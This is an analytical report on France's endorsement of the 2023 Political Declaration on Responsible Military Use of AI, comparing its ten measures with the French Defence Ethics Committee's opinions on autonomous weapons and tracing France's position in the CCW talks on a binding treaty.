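# France and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

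## What France endorsed in November 2023

In November 2023 France endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a two-page text that the United States had drafted on how armed forces should develop and use AI. It contains ten measures for defence ministries to put into practice and six commitments for the governments that endorse it. Britain, Germany, Japan and most of NATO endorsed it the same month, but China and Russia did not.

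A political declaration is a public promise between governments. It needs no ratification, and a state that breaks it faces its partners' displeasure but cannot be taken to court for it. In their clause-by-clause commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Steene and Jenks stress that endorsement neither changes a state's existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Both work at the Pentagon and Steene helped develop the declaration, so their commentary is a good guide to what the drafters meant, but it is an American reading and does not bind France.

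### The law and the vocabulary

The most important rules in this field are those of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and bound France long before 2023. Forces must distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions to limit civilian harm, and not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. France holds that these rules apply to military AI as they do to any other means of warfare, and repeated this in its 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*.

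Before fielding a weapon, a state conducts a legal review to check that it could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to do this whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the defence minister, describes France's standing procedure in the Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). Under this procedure, lawyers review a weapon as required during preparation, production and operational use, and review it again when an upgrade changes its functions enough to put the earlier legal opinion in doubt.

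The Political Declaration has its own loose definitions. Artificial intelligence means machines doing work that would normally take human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or generating recommendations. Autonomy is a spectrum, and involves a system that operates without further human intervention once someone has activated it. (France separates fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones, a line that this definition does not draw.)

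The third term, "military AI capabilities", matters most because it sets the scope of everything else. Steene and Jenks insist that it covers more than autonomous weapons. It also includes decision-support tools, software that fuses intelligence data, and payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion systems. The same ten measures therefore have to fit both a targeting system and a payroll program, which explains much of their vagueness.

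### From The Hague to the launch

The State Department released the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, traces its contents to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and the very similar principles NATO issued in 2021. It also places the declaration in a wider American effort to promote non-binding guidelines on military AI, at a time when many other states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. At the end of October 2023, more than eight months after the release, the United States had not announced any endorsing states.

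On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states at the American embassy in London. *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails for Military AI* (2023), a press article that the Washington think tank CNAS republished, names France among them. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the revised text 9 November in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The formal launch followed on 13 November.

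Published counts of the endorsers differ, partly because the list was growing weekly and only some writers include the United States. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023) counts thirty countries plus the United States at Harris's announcement. Steene and Jenks give 32 for the same event. They may have added the United States to a total that already included it, or counted a late endorser; the published accounts do not make clear which.

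France is on the list of endorsing states in the U.S. State Department's launch notice of 13 November, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The notice names 46 governments, including the United States. The following week, Vergun's article for the Pentagon's news service, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, put the total at 47. There were 54 by the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Palayer and Bruun (2025) count 58 at the end of 2024 in their SIPRI Yearbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

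No French statement on the public record explains why France endorsed the Political Declaration. France's 2025 submission to the United Nations sets out its views on governing military AI at length. It credits the REAIM summits and cites a declaration on human control that France promoted in Paris, but it does not mention the Political Declaration. The simplest guess is that France endorsed it because doing so required little change. France already carried out legal reviews, and NATO, to which it belongs, had adopted most of the same principles two years earlier.

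### The ten measures

Each measure begins with "States should". Six of the ten also contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", which leaves a ministry to judge how much is enough.

Under measure A, states should ensure that their military organisations adopt and implement the principles. Steene and Jenks read this as a warning that a foreign ministry's endorsement is not enough, because the armed forces must also change their practice.

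Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that they use military AI in line with their "respective obligations". Legal reviews are only one example, and Steene and Jenks would also accept training in the law of armed conflict or a channel for reporting violations. The obligations are "respective" because states have joined different treaties. The measure adds almost nothing for a new French weapon, because Article 36 already requires a legal review. It adds more for software that is arguably not a weapon, means or method of warfare, but the ministry chooses which step to take. States should also "consider" how AI could help them apply IHL and protect civilians, but the measure does not commit them to using it that way.

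Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The text defines neither "senior" nor "high-consequence". Steene and Jenks point out that the measure does not cover the use of AI, which they say falls under measures B, E and G. As an example of good practice, they cite a Pentagon directive under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding.

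Under measure D, states should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias. The word "unintended" is deliberate, because an army might want promotion software to favour officers with language skills, and Steene and Jenks see no reason to forbid that. They also defend "minimise" over "eliminate", because nobody can remove every unintended bias.

Under Measure E, the weakest of the ten, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI. Relevant personnel are the people who work on a given system at a given stage. Appropriate care includes obeying the law of armed conflict, but beyond that a ministry could interpret the phrase almost any way it liked.

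Measure F has more substance. A ministry should be able to inspect and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind its AI, which in practice means writing that access into contracts with suppliers. This transparency extends only to "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks rule out any implication that parliamentarians, journalists or other states should see the same material.

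Measure G covers training for the people who use a system and those who approve its use. Both should understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that fit the situation. This is partly meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and accept its recommendations by reflex. The risk is obvious for an officer who has thirty seconds to accept or reject a proposed target.

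Measure H states, with no softening adjective, that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and that engineers should design it for those uses. This is easy to apply to a system that sorts sonar signals, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which a headquarters may use for dozens of tasks that nobody listed in advance. The measure also supports the next one, since a ministry can only test a system properly if it knows what the system is for.

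Under measure I, testing should be "appropriate and rigorous" and cover the system's whole life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the ministry should monitor it to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Under measure J, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and respond, for example by switching the system off. These safeguards may themselves be autonomous. Steene and Jenks mention space rockets that monitor themselves and self-destruct faster than a human controller could act.

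Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility. They argue that testing and safeguards should be stricter when a failure would have worse consequences, and that a fixed standard would be too strict for payroll software or too lax for a missile. That is reasonable up to a point, but the ministry that wants a system also grades its risk, and the text does not provide for anyone to check the grade.

### The six commitments

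In the part of the Political Declaration on commitments, "should" becomes "will". Endorsing states will:

- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make public their commitment and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures";
- support other efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
- continue discussions among themselves;
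- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add to them;
- promote the measures to the rest of the world, without prejudice to talks in other forums.

The last proviso meant that France could endorse the text without giving up any position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

The second commitment is the most important for people outside government because it is the only one that should produce a public record of what each state has done at home. It has no deadline, format or minimum content, and the word "appropriate" lets a state withhold what it considers sensitive. A government could satisfy it with a few pages, but it would be difficult to satisfy without publishing anything.

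### From the February text to the November text

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced the twelve February guidelines nearly in full, which makes a comparison possible.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | "effective steps" | "appropriate steps" |
| Human judgment | appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | appropriate care |
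| Principles | adopt, publish and implement | adopt and implement |
| Audit | auditable methods and data | transparent to, and auditable by, relevant defence personnel |
| Automation bias | no mention | training to reduce it |
| Switching off | design systems so that operators can deactivate them | appropriate safeguards, with deactivation as an example |
| Exports | discuss how to apply the practices to exports | no mention |
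| Nuclear weapons | keep human control | no mention |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, considers every change except the nuclear one either an improvement or very minor. That is fair for the audit and automation-bias clauses but too generous about some of the other changes. One of them removed "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon's phrase for what commanders must keep when they use autonomous weapons. Without it, the ten measures contain no direct requirement of human judgment over the use of force. The declaration retains only a sentence in the preamble about a responsible human chain of command and control, and the training clause in measure G.

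The November text moved the promise to keep discussing implementation to the fourth and fifth commitments, although Depp also believes that the text abandoned it. The text did drop the sentence about exports, which matters for France because it exports arms. It also dropped the duty to publish principles, though the new commitment to release information on implementation partly makes up for this.

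The definition of AI also changed. In the February version, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, the examples of what AI does ended with "taking action". In the November version, the examples ended with "generating recommendations", and a separate sentence stated that AI could guide or change the behaviour of an autonomous physical system.

The February version called for all states to keep "human control and involvement" in every step critical to informing or carrying out a decision on the use of nuclear weapons. The November version dropped this clause. Depp says it was removed because some states feared that agreeing to rules for nuclear weapons would legitimise them. Palayer and Bruun give the same reason, but they cite Depp for it, so the explanation rests on one source.

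The removal changed very little for France. The wording comes almost unaltered from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in July 2022 to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments wrote there that they "will maintain" such control, consistent with long-standing policy, whereas the February draft used only "should". France's earlier promise is therefore firmer than the removed clause, and it still stands. The three were also the only nuclear-armed states on the November 2023 list, so the clause would have bound only nuclear-armed states that had already accepted it. Its value would have been in putting pressure on states outside the group. Depp suggests that Washington now pursue the matter with China and Russia among the five permanent members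 of the Security Council.

### Criticism and the drafters' reply

Campaigners for a treaty disliked the text from the start. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a legal ban on fully autonomous weapons, called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. The November revision did not address that objection. It does not prohibit any weapon or any use of AI on the battlefield. It also sets up no inspections, reporting body or complaints procedure, so a state that endorses it and changes nothing is unlikely to be exposed.

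Depp, who supports the Political Declaration, makes a different criticism, that a text endorsed only by states that already agree with it records a norm without changing anyone's behaviour. This applies fairly strongly to France, which had already accepted much of the content.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, takes a more favourable view in the article that CNAS republished. Kahn thinks the Political Declaration could open a practical path towards binding rules, and complains that the UN debate has stalled over "a type of system that doesn't exist yet". On this argument, the declaration's breadth is an advantage because its ten measures cover the software that already helps military staffs to choose targets, which a treaty on fully autonomous weapons would not.

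The drafters answer the charge of weakness by describing the text as the "beginning of a process". Steene and Jenks called it "still only a first step" and expected endorsing states to start exchanging best practices and lessons learned in early 2024. The fifth commitment allows those states to tighten the measures or add new ones, but it leaves the choice entirely to them and sets no deadline.

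## The Defence Ethics Committee's opinions and how they compare with the Declaration

France began setting limits on military autonomy before the Political Declaration existed. On 10 January 2020, the minister for the armed forces set up the Defence Ethics Committee and asked it for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. The committee published its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* on 29 April 2021, and followed it with an opinion on military AI in general in January 2025.

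The minister appoints the committee's eighteen members for three-year terms, renewable once. Bernard Pêcheur, an honorary section president of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has chaired it since 2020. The committee that issued the 2021 opinion included a former chief of the defence staff, a neurologist, a historian, an engineer from the national aerospace research centre and the head of a mutual bank. More than half of its members held or had held posts in the armed forces or the ministry, so they knew how the forces work, but none represented a humanitarian organisation.

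The Defence Ethics Committee only advises, and the minister may ignore its recommendations. But Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (N° 2748)*, a report for the National Assembly's European affairs committee, calls the 2021 opinion the basis of current French doctrine on LAWS.

### The argument of the 2021 opinion

The Defence Ethics Committee distrusts the word "autonomous". It argues that autonomy depends on automation, which depends on software, and that people wrote the software's rules, including any rule that lets the system disregard the others. It therefore uses the meaning from robotics, in which designers and users hand certain tasks to a machine that performs them by itself in a changing environment but within a specification. The important question is whether the machine can leave that specification.

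The committee defines a LAWS as a lethal system programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. It can also compute decisions to act without human command assessing the situation. Commanders using a PALWS first assess the situation and then, on their own responsibility, assign it tasks such as identification, classification, interception and engagement, within limits of time and space. A PALWS must also have safeguards against failure, against misuse, and against commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and to report.

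Simpler weapons fall below both categories. A naval mine or a proximity fuse reacts to its sensor in one fixed way, so the committee calls it automated. The line between automated weapons and PALWS is not clear. The committee uses the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun that detects, classifies and engages threats without human intervention, to show how hard it would be to assign blame after an accident with a PALWS. Yet Jeangène Vilmer, who sat on the committee, puts some air defence systems in the same automated category as mines in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

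The government had already renounced the use of LAWS, and the Defence Ethics Committee gives four reasons for agreeing:

- A LAWS would break the chain of command, because it could act on rules that no superior had approved.
- It would conflict with the constitutional principle that the president and government must remain free to decide how to use the armed forces.
- It would give no assurance of respecting IHL. The committee's example is a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and child-like features. Soldiers themselves do not resolve this dilemma the same way every time, so engineers have no settled answer to program.
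- It would contradict military ethics, meaning honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force. The committee even fears an identity crisis in the ranks.

The arguments from command and from the constitution follow almost directly from the definition of LAWS, since a weapon that can leave its commander's framework is already outside command. The IHL argument adds more, but it also applies to PALWS, because a PALWS searching a town for armed men could meet the same adolescent.

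The committee opposes manufacturing and exporting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), as well as using them. It still wants research into autonomy to continue, so that France keeps up technologically, can counter LAWS that others develop, and can defend itself if a state or terrorist group uses them. Legal review and an ethical framework should prevent this research from leading to weapons beyond human control. But the committee does not say how close engineers may come to building a working LAWS in order to learn how to defeat one.

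The 2025 opinion is more permissive about research. The committee wants the scope of research programmes to stay open, with no prohibitions, because French forces need to know what an enemy could use. In the English version, one principle is that research "must be conducted in a fully responsible manner", which reads as a duty. The French original, the Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, requires that researchers be *able* to conduct it responsibly, which reads more like a permission. In June 2026, Pribetich opposed an amendment based on this principle, arguing that research teams given full autonomy as a goal will end up producing killer robots. The European affairs committee rejected the amendment.

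PALWS are a different matter. The ethics committee sees real military benefits in them, such as defending a base against a swarm of armed drones that arrives too fast for human gunners. It would accept them under five conditions, the "5 Cs":

- command: a formal chain of responsibility, and for every mission a framework that only the chain of command can change;
- risk control: technical and operational validation, with lessons from use fed back to engineers and lawyers;
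- compliance: legal checks throughout the system's life;
- competence: training for everyone from operators to strategic leaders;
- confidence: formal qualification of critical functions, and national control over the hardware and software behind them.

### A loitering munition on either side of the line

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives onto it. Jeangène Vilmer lists two existing models, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, among weapons that could count as PALWS.

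Suppose a commander has confirmed that enemy armour is moving through a valley that civilians have left. The commander sets a munition to search for tanks in a five-by-ten-kilometre area for forty minutes, and to break off if it cannot classify a vehicle with confidence. The munition finds a tank and destroys it without anyone approving that strike. It is a PALWS because the commander assessed the situation and fixed the target type, area, time and conditions beforehand.

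If the commander enlarges the box by radio, the munition is still a PALWS, because the chain of command has approved the new framework. The munition may also pass a task to a second munition inside the box, but it would need approval to send that munition outside. It would become a LAWS if engineers changed its software so that, when it found no tanks, it could widen its own search area, or add lorries to its target list because it had learned that lorries travel with tanks. The definition depends on what the weapon can do, so the munition would be a LAWS as soon as the engineers installed the software, even if it never left the box.

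A promise to supervise the munition closely would not change its classification. Under principle P5 of the Defence Ethics Committee, the distinction must rest on technical and organisational safeguards as well as proper human use. For this munition, the safeguards might include a boundary that its guidance software cannot alter, an abort command, and self-destruction if it loses contact.

The example also shows that a PALWS does not need a human to approve each shot. Pribetich writes that PALWS leave the final decision to engage to a human, but under the 2021 definition a commander can assign engagement to the system as one of its tasks. The committee's checklist for legal reviews does not settle whether a system should be able to fire without human intervention.

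### The dispute over the line

Pribetich, whose report argues for a treaty, finds the criterion too formal and easy to circumvent. A threshold gives states a reason to build weapons just below it and keep the means to cross it quickly, and he thinks they would certainly cross it in wartime. He compares this, with reservations, to nuclear thresholds. The munition described above illustrates his concern well, because only a software update separates its two versions.

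P5 answers part of this objection. If a weapon needs built-in barriers to count as a PALWS, then a munition whose limits could be lifted by a quick update does not obviously qualify. The Defence Ethics Committee also wants a regulated process whenever the forces change what a PALWS may be used for. These requirements would help prevent the limits from being loosened through carelessness, but they would do much less to stop a government that had decided to abandon them, because the ministry that certifies the safeguards could also remove them, and the committee provides for no outside inspection.

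The committee's own text weakens the line further, and Pribetich's argument is the stronger one here. P5 refers to "technical and organisational safeguards", but its introductory paragraph says "technical *or* organisational", in which case a standing order might be enough. In the same paragraph, the committee accepts that in exceptional cases overriding the specifications could bring an advantage and be acceptable to commanders. Guideline G7 requires the chain of command to validate any new framework in an emergency, so the committee probably means that a human would authorise the override, but it does not say so. It also accepts that a PALWS may carry learning software able to change its rules during a mission, as long as the chain of command prevails. The munition that adds lorries to its list could then fall on either side of the line, depending on whether somebody had to approve the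 change.

Jeangène Vilmer considers another objection, that by renouncing a weapon nobody wants, France has made the realistic category, PALWS, look acceptable. He calls the concern legitimate, but replies that the committee wanted a more exact vocabulary because autonomy comes in degrees, and that each PALWS must still meet the criteria. The reply is fair, but he also writes that full autonomy would make weapons "militarily useless". If so, France gives up very little by renouncing LAWS, and the 5 Cs are the demanding part of the opinion.

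The Defence Ethics Committee acknowledges that the International Committee of the Red Cross considers some weapons autonomous that French military doctrine calls semi-autonomous, and that the difference matters for weapons already in service.

French deputies have kept the distinction despite the criticism. On 17 June 2026, the day it examined Pribetich's report, the European affairs committee adopted an amendment that wrote the distinction into the resolution. The sponsors, led by Constance Le Grip, feared that the text would otherwise cover missile defences and targeting aids that French forces already use or are developing. Pribetich supported the amendment and gave a guided missile as an example of a PALWS, although a missile that only homes in on a target a human has chosen seems closer to the ethics committee's automated category.

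The deputies rejected Le Grip's proposal to replace "effective" human control with "appropriate" human control. Under her wording, control would include steps taken before launch, such as checking data and setting limits in time and space. For Pribetich, control is effective only if a person understands the system, can monitor it, and has the time and power to stop it. The loitering munition easily meets Le Grip's standard, but it meets Pribetich's only if its operator can monitor it and call it off after launch.

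### The January 2025 opinion and decision support

The 2021 opinion left out software that informs a decision to fire but does not itself fire. The committee thought such software raised separate ethical questions and postponed them. Its 2025 opinion for the French Ministry of the Armed Forces addresses those questions and contains nine principles and twelve guidelines.

Three of the principles concern war in general: France will use force only within international law, the whole nation must contribute to defence, and a just cause does not excuse unlawful means. The fourth places military AI under the same law as other military activity. The rest cover responsible research, the independence of military doctors, the need to define and test the uses of every system, the primacy of the commander's assessment, and the duty to report delegated decisions to a higher authority. The guidelines are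 more practical and range from data and cybersecurity to ergonomics and AI's long-term effect on relations between people.

On decision support, the committee starts from the view that an AI technology is not itself a weapon, so a treaty could not prohibit it as one, although some uses of it may still be unlawful methods of warfare. The committee therefore stresses the importance of a full legal review whenever AI is built into a system that the forces use, particularly for identifying or classifying targets or opening fire. A program that proposes targets to a headquarters would get the review that the 2021 opinion recommended only for lethal weapons. This is the most important addition, and it may be needed soon, since the committee's list of potential uses includes "targeting support, or even targeting".

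In its 2025 opinion, the committee also states that humans must continue to decide which risks to accept, and that operators and commanders must keep the right to depart from the system's result. It treats doubts that come from intuition as legitimate and says training should prevent over-reliance on the system.

Other passages in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces text give automation a larger role. The committee says that when an overloaded commander has to decide fast, the tool should be robust enough to propose reliable "instinctive solutions", and that in a saturation attack the forces must be able to automate some tasks entirely. But an overloaded commander is poorly placed to use a right to disagree, and the committee asks commanders who have doubts to make checks only "whenever possible". Its remedy is to let commanders raise or lower the level of automation as circumstances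 change, which is sensible but leaves the hardest decision, how much to automate, to the same overloaded commander.

### The opinions beside the ten measures

The 2021 opinion predates the Political Declaration. The 2025 opinion came fourteen months after France endorsed the Declaration, but the committee does not mention the Declaration in it. So even if the opinions agree with the Declaration in content, they are not evidence that France was carrying it out.

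| Measure | Closest passages in the opinions | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement principles | 2021: G1, on regular updates | Weak, since the committee cannot implement anything |
| B. Legal compliance | 2021: G15; 2025: guideline 1 | Strong |
| C. Senior oversight | 2021: G5, G11; 2025: guideline 9 | Partial |
| D. Unintended bias | No guideline | None |
| E. Appropriate care | 2021: P2, G23; 2025: guideline 10 | Loose |
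| F. Audit | 2021: G18, G20; 2025: transparency criterion | Strong |
| G. Training | 2021: G21 to G24; 2025: guidelines 7 and 8 | Strong, and broader |
| H. Defined uses | 2021: G6; 2025: principle 7 | Strong |
| I. Lifecycle testing | 2021: G13, G18; 2025: principle 7, guideline 2 | Strong |
| J. Safeguards and deactivation | 2021: G17 | Strong, but only for weapons |

G15 is as loose as measure B on legal review, since it calls only for "appropriate methods" of monitoring legality. But the surrounding text goes further. The Defence Ethics Committee wants a complete review whenever engineers develop decision-making autonomy in a lethal weapon, and it lists questions for the reviewers that are more specific than anything in the Declaration. They include how the system will designate targets, what it must do when it is uncertain about collateral damage, and whether it keeps learning during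 missions.

The committee's opinions match the Declaration most closely on training. The Declaration's Measure G covers people who use a system or approve its use, while the committee's G21 to G24 also cover engineers, researchers and diplomats, and start with initial military training. Both texts warn against trusting the machine blindly. In 2025 the committee added that soldiers should learn to notice when an AI function has degraded, and should still be able to fight without AI.

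The committee's G13 and the Declaration's measure I both call for testing across a system's life, and G18 adds formal qualification for critical functions. The Declaration accepts systems that keep learning if the ministry monitors their safety features. The committee prefers to keep machine learning offline so that engineers control the data and the changes, but G9 allows learning during a mission under specified conditions.

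Neither measure J of the Declaration nor the Committee's G17 strictly requires that a system can be deactivated. Measure J gives deactivation as an example, and G17 includes emergency deactivation "if necessary". G17 is more ambitious in its purpose, since it aims to keep the weapon under human control, while measure J aims to limit the damage from failures. But G17 applies only to partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS), while measure J covers all military AI.

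The opinions match the Declaration less closely on senior oversight. Under the French Defence Code, the chief of staff of each service decides whether to bring a system into service, after consulting the chief of the defence staff. But neither opinion specifically calls for senior officials to oversee development, as measure C does.

The Declaration's largest gap compared with the French committee's opinions is that it renounces no class of weapon. A state could endorse it and still build and export a munition that widens its own search area, provided that the state defined the intended use broadly, reviewed and tested the weapon, and kept some safeguard. The French committee would refuse the use, manufacture and export of such a munition.

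The Defence Ethics Committee considers transparency towards citizens necessary and wants France to make its position explicit abroad. However, its opinions do not ask the ministry to report on what it has done, whereas the Declaration asks states to do so, though only loosely.

The clearest omission from the committee's opinions is bias, which France should address under measure D. The 2021 opinion mentions it only as a risk, in a summary of the Red Cross's concerns about machine learning. Its remarks on cognitive bias concern operators' errors, which belong under measure G. None of the 2025 principles or guidelines mentions bias, and they treat training data mainly as a question of control, sovereignty and contamination. But even if an army owned all its data and kept it secure, a classifier trained on footage from one region could mistake farm vehicles for military ones in another. The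 testing that the committee demands in both opinions might catch this, if the testers looked for it. The gap is wider for recruitment and promotion software, which the 2021 opinion does not cover and the 2025 opinion barely touches. In 2025 the committee's main concern about human resources, finance and logistics systems was that civilian rules could hinder operations.

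## France's position on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Unlike the United States, France supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The two countries debate the issue in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. France wants to negotiate there because the main military powers are members. But those powers can also block any decision, and states have not opened formal negotiations since the talks began in 2013.

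### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty to which states can add protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Existing protocols cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, but none covers autonomous weapons. The treaty has 128 states parties, according to *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri. The parties decide by consensus, so one objector can stop the others from adopting a protocol or even starting to negotiate one.

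In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". France launched the experts' meetings in 2014, and Germany chaired them for the next two years. In *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016), a member of the French delegation to those meetings thought a ban unlikely and predicted a code of good practice instead.

The CCW's 2016 review conference set up a group of governmental experts, whose meetings international organisations, campaigners and academics also attend. The group drafts texts and makes recommendations to the states parties, which make the decisions. The states parties agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but at the next review conference, in December 2021, they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Bannenberg (2022), in *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, called this a missed opportunity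 and asked whether negotiations should move outside the CCW. The group later received the more cautious task of drafting "a set of elements of an instrument" in time for the November 2026 review conference. Its working draft is known as the rolling text.

### The two-tier approach

France would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. It makes the case most fully in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, which has an annex written with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway.

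The annex defines "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as any system that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. It excludes remotely piloted weapons, automated systems, and systems whose autonomy is limited to minor functions such as holding altitude. The definition includes the partially autonomous systems (PALWS) that French doctrine distinguishes from LAWS. France's domestic renunciation of LAWS therefore covers only some of the systems that the seven governments call LAWS in Geneva.

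The seven governments would prohibit autonomous weapons that:

- are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot distinguish civilians and soldiers out of action from enemy combatants;
- have effects that their users cannot limit, anticipate and control as the law requires;
- cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command".

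Most of this list restates existing law. The governments write that weapons which cannot comply with IHL are "de facto prohibited". The exception is the ban on weapons completely outside human control, defined as systems able to set their own objectives, or to change their programme or mission without human validation. This definition is close to the Defence Ethics Committee's definition of a LAWS. The ban would cover a loitering munition that adds lorries to its own target list, while one that hunts tanks within a fixed area would only be regulated. The word "completely" weakens the ban, because a government could argue that a weapon which usually stays within its limits is never completely outside human control.

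For the weapons that remain lawful, each state would have to:

- assess whether it can use the system lawfully, given its technical performance and expected targets;
- test and certify the system, and train its operators;
- control or limit the types of target, and the duration, area and scale of an operation;
- preserve human control throughout the system's life.

France would let each state choose how to do this. States would exchange good practice voluntarily, and a proposed committee of independent technical experts would report on new technology. France does not propose that the committee check whether states comply.

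### Why France thinks partial autonomy can be controlled

France's approach depends on humans being able to control partially autonomous lethal weapons systems (PALWS). France argues that people can exercise this control at several stages of a weapon's life, and that "sufficient" control requires informed decisions about deployment and enough information about the likely target, the weapon and the surroundings. People must understand the system well enough to predict its behaviour. They must set the time, area and purpose of its mission, remain able to monitor its reliability, and approve any substantial change to the mission. They must also be able to judge distinction, proportionality and precaution for themselves. A fully autonomous weapon does not meet these requirements because it can discard the mission that a commander approved.

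The argument works well for a short mission in a place that is unlikely to change. A commander who sends a munition over an empty valley for forty minutes can reasonably judge the strike in advance. The argument is weaker for a weapon that waits for hours near a town, because civilians may arrive after the commander has judged the risk to them. Monitoring would help, but only while the weapon can still communicate, and an enemy will try to jam its signal. France also qualifies the list with "to the extent required by international humanitarian law", so the list does not settle how much control the law requires, which is the question states have been disputing.

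In June 2026, Constance Le Grip, a deputy from President Macron's party, defended an amendment on "appropriate" control, which failed. Pribetich records her written argument that stronger control before launch permits greater autonomy afterwards. Le Grip also described "appropriate" control, judged case by case, as the position France has defended for years in the group of experts. The 2024 submission uses "sufficient" instead. An engineer could not tell from either word whether a human must be able to call off a particular strike.

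### From a framework to a protocol

France has become more specific about the legal form it wants. In 2021 it offered the experts "possible consensus recommendations" and, with Germany, an outline for a "normative and operational framework". In March 2024, it and the six other governments proposed elements of an "instrument". In its 2024 submission, France went further and supported "the negotiation and adoption of an Additional Protocol to the CCW", which would be a treaty binding on the states that accept it.

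Earlier in the same document, however, France writes only that the instrument "could take the form of" a protocol. It also sets two "cumulative conditions" for dealing with autonomous weapons: the talks must continue within the CCW, and the instrument must follow the two-tier approach. France therefore offers no support in this submission for a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

The UN General Assembly is the obvious alternative, since it decides by vote and no state has a veto. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported on 2 November that 164 states had voted for a resolution on these weapons. Kamala Harris had announced the first endorsers of the Political Declaration the day before. According to the article, the resolution had hardly any concrete consequences beyond its warnings, because it mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The Assembly adopted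 it in December as resolution 78/241, and France's submission is a reply to it.

The UN General Assembly then adopted two more resolutions. In December 2024, *Systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* affirmed that international law, including human rights law and criminal law, applies to autonomous weapons. A year later, in *A/RES/80/57*, states took note of the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a binding instrument. UN resolutions do not list votes by country, and a vote for a report would reveal little about a state's view of a treaty. In its written reply, which is better evidence, France calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and urges states not to undermine the experts' progress.

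When the experts met in September 2025, several states supported continuing to work from the rolling text. Pribetich does not name them but lists France, Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain among the EU members that have backed the idea of a binding instrument.

### The deputies' resolution

On 5 May 2026 the Socialist deputies Pierre Pribetich and Anna Pic, joined by their group's president, Boris Vallaud, and its other members, submitted a resolution supporting a binding treaty. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and does not bind the government. Pribetich told colleagues that it would give the executive "an indication" and that deputies were not negotiators.

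The European affairs committee amended and adopted it on 17 June. Besides writing the distinction between LAWS and PALWS into the text, the committee:

- deleted a call for the European institutions to take up the opening of negotiations;
- deleted a request that the French government put the subject on the EU's agenda;
- specified the November 2026 conference as the occasion for promoting negotiations;
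- replaced an invitation to draw up a doctrine with a demand that France clarify its position publicly.

Pribetich had proposed replacing the call to the European institutions with one asking the EU's Council to draw up a common position, but the deletion made his amendment void. The committee had thus removed the paragraphs meant to bring about a common European position but left a title in favour of one. The official texts differ on the result. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne* (2026), the separately printed committee text, still contains the request about the EU's agenda, while the version in Pribetich's report omits it.

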